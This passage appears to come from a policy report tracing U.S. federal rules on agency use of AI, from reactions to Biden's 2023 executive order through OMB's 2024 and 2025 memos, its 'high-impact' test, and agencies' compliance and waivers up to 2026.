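Most of the signers who commented on 30 October praised the order and asked for more. In the Leadership Conference's *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step*, Maya Wiley said the White House "has already adopted the AI Bill of Rights", though the coalition's September letter had still been asking Biden to adopt it. She said the order would put its principles into practice inside the government. In the same statement, Alondra Nelson called the order a "meaningful step" and said there was more work to do to make the Blueprint "the architecture for federal regulation and oversight of AI".

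The order's treatment of policing drew the most criticism. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had signed both of the coalition's letters to Biden, credited him with putting several of the Blueprint's principles into practice. But it said he had not done enough about harmful uses by law enforcement, such as discriminatory facial recognition. Seeley George (2023), of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which had signed the September letter, called this a "gaping hole" and complained that the main action required on police AI was to write reports. That is accurate for state and local police, but it overlooks the minimum practices for federal agencies. She also warned that agencies might "do the bare minimum", and the qualifiers in section 10.1 left them room to do so.

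Several groups wanted outright bans, which the coalition had not requested. UnidosUS applauded the order but called for bans on mass surveillance and on facial recognition without a court order, and for independent audits of government systems. Seeley George argued that no "best practice" exists for some decisions, including sentencing and firing workers, because AI should not make them at all.

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group that had not signed the letters, rejected the approach altogether. S.T.O.P. (2023) described many of the proposals as "regulatory theater" and argued that companies and agencies can easily game AI audits. It wanted to make lawsuits easier by having courts presume, in certain cases, that an AI system had caused the alleged harm unless the defendant proved otherwise. Its criticism of audits applies equally to the coalition's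 plan, because barring the use of systems that fail an independent assessment does little good if the assessment is unreliable.

In the Washington Examiner's *What Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order does on equity and diversity*, the ACLU's Cody Venzke spoke positively of the order, saying it "invokes existing civil rights authority to address discriminatory AI throughout the government". This was close to what the ACLU had requested in August. The newspaper also quoted conservative opponents. Christopher Rufo, of the Manhattan Institute think tank, said Biden wanted to embed critical race theory and diversity programmes "into every aspect of AI". Gene Hamilton, of America First Legal, predicted race-based benefits and prosecutions in which "no human actually makes the decisions". Hamilton's prediction does not fit the text, since human consideration of adverse decisions was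 one of the six practices. Rufo objected to the order's equity goals themselves, which Biden had stated openly.

Many of the order's supporters wanted Congress to act next. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, called the order a "vital step" but "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action", as Wilkins reported for the news site Common Dreams. Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI* urged Congress to write the order's principles into law and prohibit certain biometric recognition technologies.

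### Did the letters make a difference?

Representative Jayapal and Senator Markey thought the order had met their demands. In *Jayapal, Markey Statement on President Biden’s AI Executive Order* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2023), they applauded the administration for "heeding our call to include key principles" from the Blueprint. However, their letter of 11 October had asked for all five principles and the detailed practices. They sent it only 19 days before the signing, when the 36-page order was probably close to finished. Wiley said more cautiously that the administration "took seriously the concerns of the civil rights community".

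The dates suggest that much of section 10 would have happened anyway. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* had already promised OMB's guidance in May 2023, before any of the joint letters. Vice President Harris announced the 26-page draft two days after Biden signed the order, and Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB was clearly working on it beforehand. OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 as well as the order when it published the draft.

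The demands that went beyond the administration's existing plans are a better test of the letters' influence. Biden did not accept the binding conditions for grantees, the 90-day plans, the ban on systems that did not follow the Blueprint or the limits on data collection, and he kept an exception for national security. The council is the main evidence that the letters had an effect, although a president coordinating an order across so many departments might have created one without being asked.

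The letters may have had more effect on the choice of sources in section 10.1(b)(iv). Biden could have told OMB to rely on the NIST framework alone, which would have left agencies to set their own tolerance for risk. The coalition had argued against that in August and September. But OSTP was also helping OMB with the guidance and had its own reasons to want its Blueprint included.

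## The agency rules that followed and what survived the order's revocation

OMB issued its final guidance, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024, the last day Biden's order allowed. OMB expanded the order's six practices to fifteen. It added testing before deployment and a right to opt out, two safeguards that Biden had left off his list. The memo also covered independent regulatory agencies, which Biden had excluded from the order, because OMB used a broader definition of "agency" from federal information law.

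### How the 2024 memo worked

Agencies first had to decide which of their uses of AI were "rights-impacting". A use qualified if the AI's output served as a "principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. A parallel category covered AI that could endanger safety.

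OMB also listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including facial recognition by police, tenant screening, hiring decisions and the detection of benefit fraud. The threshold for these uses was lower, because the AI only had to "significantly influence" the outcome. An agency's chief AI officer could decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, but only after a written risk assessment of the specific system. The officer then had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary.

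Nine practices applied to both categories. Before using a system, the agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review the risks at least once a year, train the staff who operated it and describe it in plain language in the public inventory.

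An agency using rights-impacting AI had to meet six more requirements. It had to check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups and reduce harmful disparities, monitor for new ones, and consult the communities affected. It also had to tell people when AI had contributed to an adverse decision about them, and give them a human review and a way to opt out, though OMB qualified the last two requirements with "where practicable".

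Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the practices or stop using the AI. This was close to the coalition's strictest demand, which Biden had left OMB to settle. But OMB could extend the deadline once, by up to a year, for a system that could not feasibly comply in time. An agency's own chief AI officer could also waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers did not expire, but the officer had to certify each year that they were still valid. The same officer was responsible for promoting AI within the agency, which gave some officers a reason to grant waivers readily.

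### What OMB took from the Blueprint

OMB copied parts of the Blueprint closely. Friedler and Selbst compare the two texts and show that OMB's definition of rights-impacting AI lists the same three kinds of impact as the Blueprint, in slightly different words. Both texts call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices, when available", in conditions that mirror real use. OMB also kept the Blueprint's phrase "fallback and escalation system" in its requirement for human review.

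The memo was narrower than the Blueprint in other ways. The Blueprint applies to any system with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people, while the memo covered systems whose output was a principal basis for a decision. OMB also excluded software that only follows rules written by people, so a hand-written scoring formula for benefit claims would fall under the Blueprint but not the memo. OMB told agencies only to meet their existing duties on explanations.

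OMB largely left out data privacy. Friedler and Selbst report, anecdotally, that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 was sufficient, which made new privacy rules hard to justify internally. They add that a different office within OMB handled privacy than led the drafting. The Blueprint's limits on data collection did not become binding. OMB mentioned the Blueprint only as one of several sources of additional practices that agencies were "encouraged" to adopt.

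### OMB's answers to the comments

OMB received 208 written comments on its draft, including those from the Leadership Conference, CDT and the Center for American Progress. It replied in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which does not link requests to the commenters who made them.

Some commenters feared that agencies would label policing or immigration tools as national security systems to avoid the rules. Others wanted OMB to remove the exemptions for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. OMB made no changes in response, pointing out that Biden's order had excluded national security systems and that federal law limits which systems qualify. It also kept a separate exemption that freed intelligence agencies from the minimum practices even for systems that were not national security systems.

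Biden issued the promised national security memorandum in October 2024. His order had required it to set risk-management practices for national security uses of AI. In June 2026 Trump sent national security agencies a new memo. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that it called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and for protecting advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

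Commenters also asked OMB to make its approval of agency budgets depend on compliance. OMB declined to "precommit" to such penalties, partly because neither the statutes nor the order specified them. Some commenters also wanted OMB to limit or abolish waivers. OMB kept them but added the yearly certification and required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver with the reasons for it.

OMB rejected several other requests. It refused to ban predictive policing or emotion recognition, arguing that agencies could use AI where they could manage the risks. It would not extend the practices to state and local programmes that receive federal money, although it encouraged agencies to consider them when choosing grant criteria. Many commenters thought the draft's deadline of 1 August was too early, and OMB postponed it by four months.

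Commenters disagreed about whether agencies should collect more data on race and other characteristics to test for discrimination. Upturn's letter and the coalition's differed on the same question. OMB compromised by focusing on data that agencies could already readily use. This avoided new collection, but an agency with poor demographic records would have trouble finding a disparity.

### The revocation and the 2025 memo

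President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the 2024 memo remained in place until OMB replaced it. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy and gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo.

OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), on 3 April. It is about a third shorter and urges agencies to remove "bureaucratic" obstacles to AI. But Friedler and Selbst were struck mainly by how much OMB had kept. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories and follow minimum practices for the riskiest uses. They still had to stop using AI that did not comply, this time within 365 days, by 3 April 2026.

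OMB merged the rights and safety categories into a single category, "high-impact" AI, and reduced the practices to seven: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. It dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions and the right to opt out. It also exempted limited pilot programmes if the chief AI officer approved them.

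The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared from the text. Agencies no longer had to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, but they did have to monitor for effects that might violate civil rights law and describe how they planned to reduce any expected harm, such as "unlawful discrimination". Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some cuts might be simple editing, since merging the categories made parts of the old text redundant, but they think OMB more likely meant to weaken the protections. In a later order, Trump said that treating disparate impact as discrimination "violates our Constitution", which supports their reading. Friedler and Selbst reject this as a statement of current law, but agencies answer to the president.

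OMB also narrowed its presumption about listed uses of AI. In 2024 it presumed that a listed use was rights-impacting if the AI significantly influenced the outcome. The 2025 memo presumes that a listed use is high-impact only if the AI already serves as a principal basis for a decision. Under that memo, an official below the chief AI officer can decide that a listed use is not high-impact, as long as the official notifies the chief in writing. The agency must still publish a summary of the decision.

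### Why the guidance outlasted the order

The 2024 memo had three sources: Biden's order and two laws that Trump could not revoke, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act. OMB cites both laws in the official copy of the 2025 memo, along with Trump's Executive Order 13960 of 2020. It had also cited them earlier, when a commenter questioned its power to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI.

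Besides the guidance and the inventories, these laws required agencies to publish compliance plans. They also covered civil rights and civil liberties, so OMB could not drop those subjects completely. The equity provisions were more vulnerable because the 2024 memo took its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" from Executive Order 14091, which Trump revoked on the same day as Executive Order 14110.

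The statutes explain why there is still a memo better than they explain why it kept the duty to stop. Congress did not write the minimum practices, and OMB removed notice and the opt-out without any change in the law. Friedler and Selbst suggest further reasons for the continuity: agencies need practical instructions under any president, some White House technology officials had served in earlier administrations, and starting again would have meant repeating a lot of work, including public comment. OMB could still weaken the remaining requirements in a later revision.

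### A fraud-detection system under each set of rules

Suppose a federal agency that pays disability benefits buys a model trained on past cases to score new claims for fraud, and staff suspend payment when the score is high. The table compares what the agency would have to do under the coalition's demand and under each memo.

| Question | Coalition's demand | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
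| Do the rules apply? | Yes | Presumed rights-impacting | Presumed high-impact if the score is a principal basis for the decision |
| Test before use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare results across groups? | Yes | Yes | Not specifically |
| Tell claimants that AI was involved? | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision | No |
| Offer human review? | Yes | Where practicable | When appropriate |
| Allow an opt-out? | Where appropriate | Not for a system used solely against fraud | No |
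| What if the system does not comply? | Do not use it | Stop, unless OMB extends the deadline or the agency grants a waiver | Stop, unless the agency grants a waiver |

Notice would matter most to a claimant whose payments stopped because an algorithm wrongly flagged their claim. In 2024 OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision that required notice. Under the 2025 memo the claimant should still be able to appeal, and other laws may require the agency to give reasons, but the agency does not have to disclose that an algorithm flagged the claim. The claimant could then spend the appeal proving their disability without ever questioning the algorithm's score. The Blueprint's Medicaid case involved much the same problem.

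If a caseworker reviews every flagged claim before suspending payment, the agency could argue under either memo that the caseworker's judgement, not the score, is the principal basis for the decision. Under the 2024 memo, its chief AI officer would have had to support that argument with a risk assessment. Under the 2025 memo, a lower official could make the argument in writing, and none of the minimum practices would apply. The Blueprint's test would still cover the system, because a score that decides which claims are reviewed can meaningfully affect people.

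Neither memo would help if a state ran the programme with federal money. The coalition's demand would have helped in that case, if the president could find the authority to impose it.

### How agencies have complied

Some agencies took the first deadline more seriously than others. Friedler and Selbst looked at the 2024 inventories, which were due after Trump had won the election. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 145 uses that affected rights or safety and had extensions for almost all of them. Where it had no extension, its assessments were detailed. For a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide, the VA acknowledged that performance was "degrading over time" and explained how it checked for bias. The Justice Department reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. Under key risks, it wrote "None" for every system it had to assess, including biometric tools and the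 gunshot detector ShotSpotter, which has a known problem with false alerts.

The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Agencies classed 12% as high-impact, compared with roughly 16% that affected rights or safety the year before. The number in the top category still rose from roughly 340 to 430 because total reported uses grew so much. Part of that growth came from NASA, which began to report research projects and went from 18 uses to 425.

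Agencies also reported that they had decided 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumed they were. They often said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, of the Brookings Institution, called that test "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that the test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and that asking whether AI was part of the decision at all would be easier. Friedler had contributed to the 2024 memo, which used the same test in its definition.

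When the second deadline passed on 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The VA filled in the compliance details for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and took four others out of use. NASA said its one high-impact system had the right safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.

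The Energy Department instead removed the high-impact label from both of its deployed systems that had it, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management tool. These may have been reasonable corrections, since one of the Energy Department's systems was Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but they also removed the duty to comply. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had not posted updates. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people by photographing their faces. The missing update does not prove that Homeland Security had ignored the practices, and a partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days.

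Waivers have been rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to report them. FedScoop described only one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that the rules do not apply.

Most of this evidence comes from the agencies themselves. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that some offices are unsure what to report and that the inventories are never fully consistent. A completed inventory field shows that someone answered the question, which is weaker evidence than an outside test of the system. Friedler also noticed that the VA's 2025 entries lacked much of the detail she had valued a year earlier.

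### New rules and the coalition's response in 2026

The minimum practices apply to government contractors because OMB's April 2025 purchasing memo requires contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with them, as Friedler and Selbst note. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, then wrote AI-specific purchasing rules to take effect on 19 October 2026. The rules include changes that industry groups requested during a public comment period (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). In 2023, the Chamber of Commerce had complained that this kind of consultation on binding rules was missing.

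CDT, one of the campaign's three organisers, has pressed agencies to carry out the remaining practices. Quinn Anex-Ries, a CDT policy analyst, told FedScoop in April 2026 that without them, some of the riskiest federal tools had no "real oversight". He said agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, so it was "pretty concerning" if some still could not report progress.

The principal-basis test came up again in August, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies on AI in recruitment. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported OPM's view that software used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic before adopting its work, the official supplies the justification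 for the decision. OMB's 2025 memo lists hiring among the uses presumed to be high-impact and allows for a high-impact finding even when a human oversees the decision.

OPM's reasoning depends on how thorough the review is. An official who reads a candidate's whole file may well reach an independent judgement, but one with hundreds of applications may read only those the software recommends. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates, with "a pretty big bearing" on who gets the job, and still not be subject to the minimum practices. He stressed that a high-impact label adds safeguards and does not ban the tool, as OPM had also reminded agencies in its memo.
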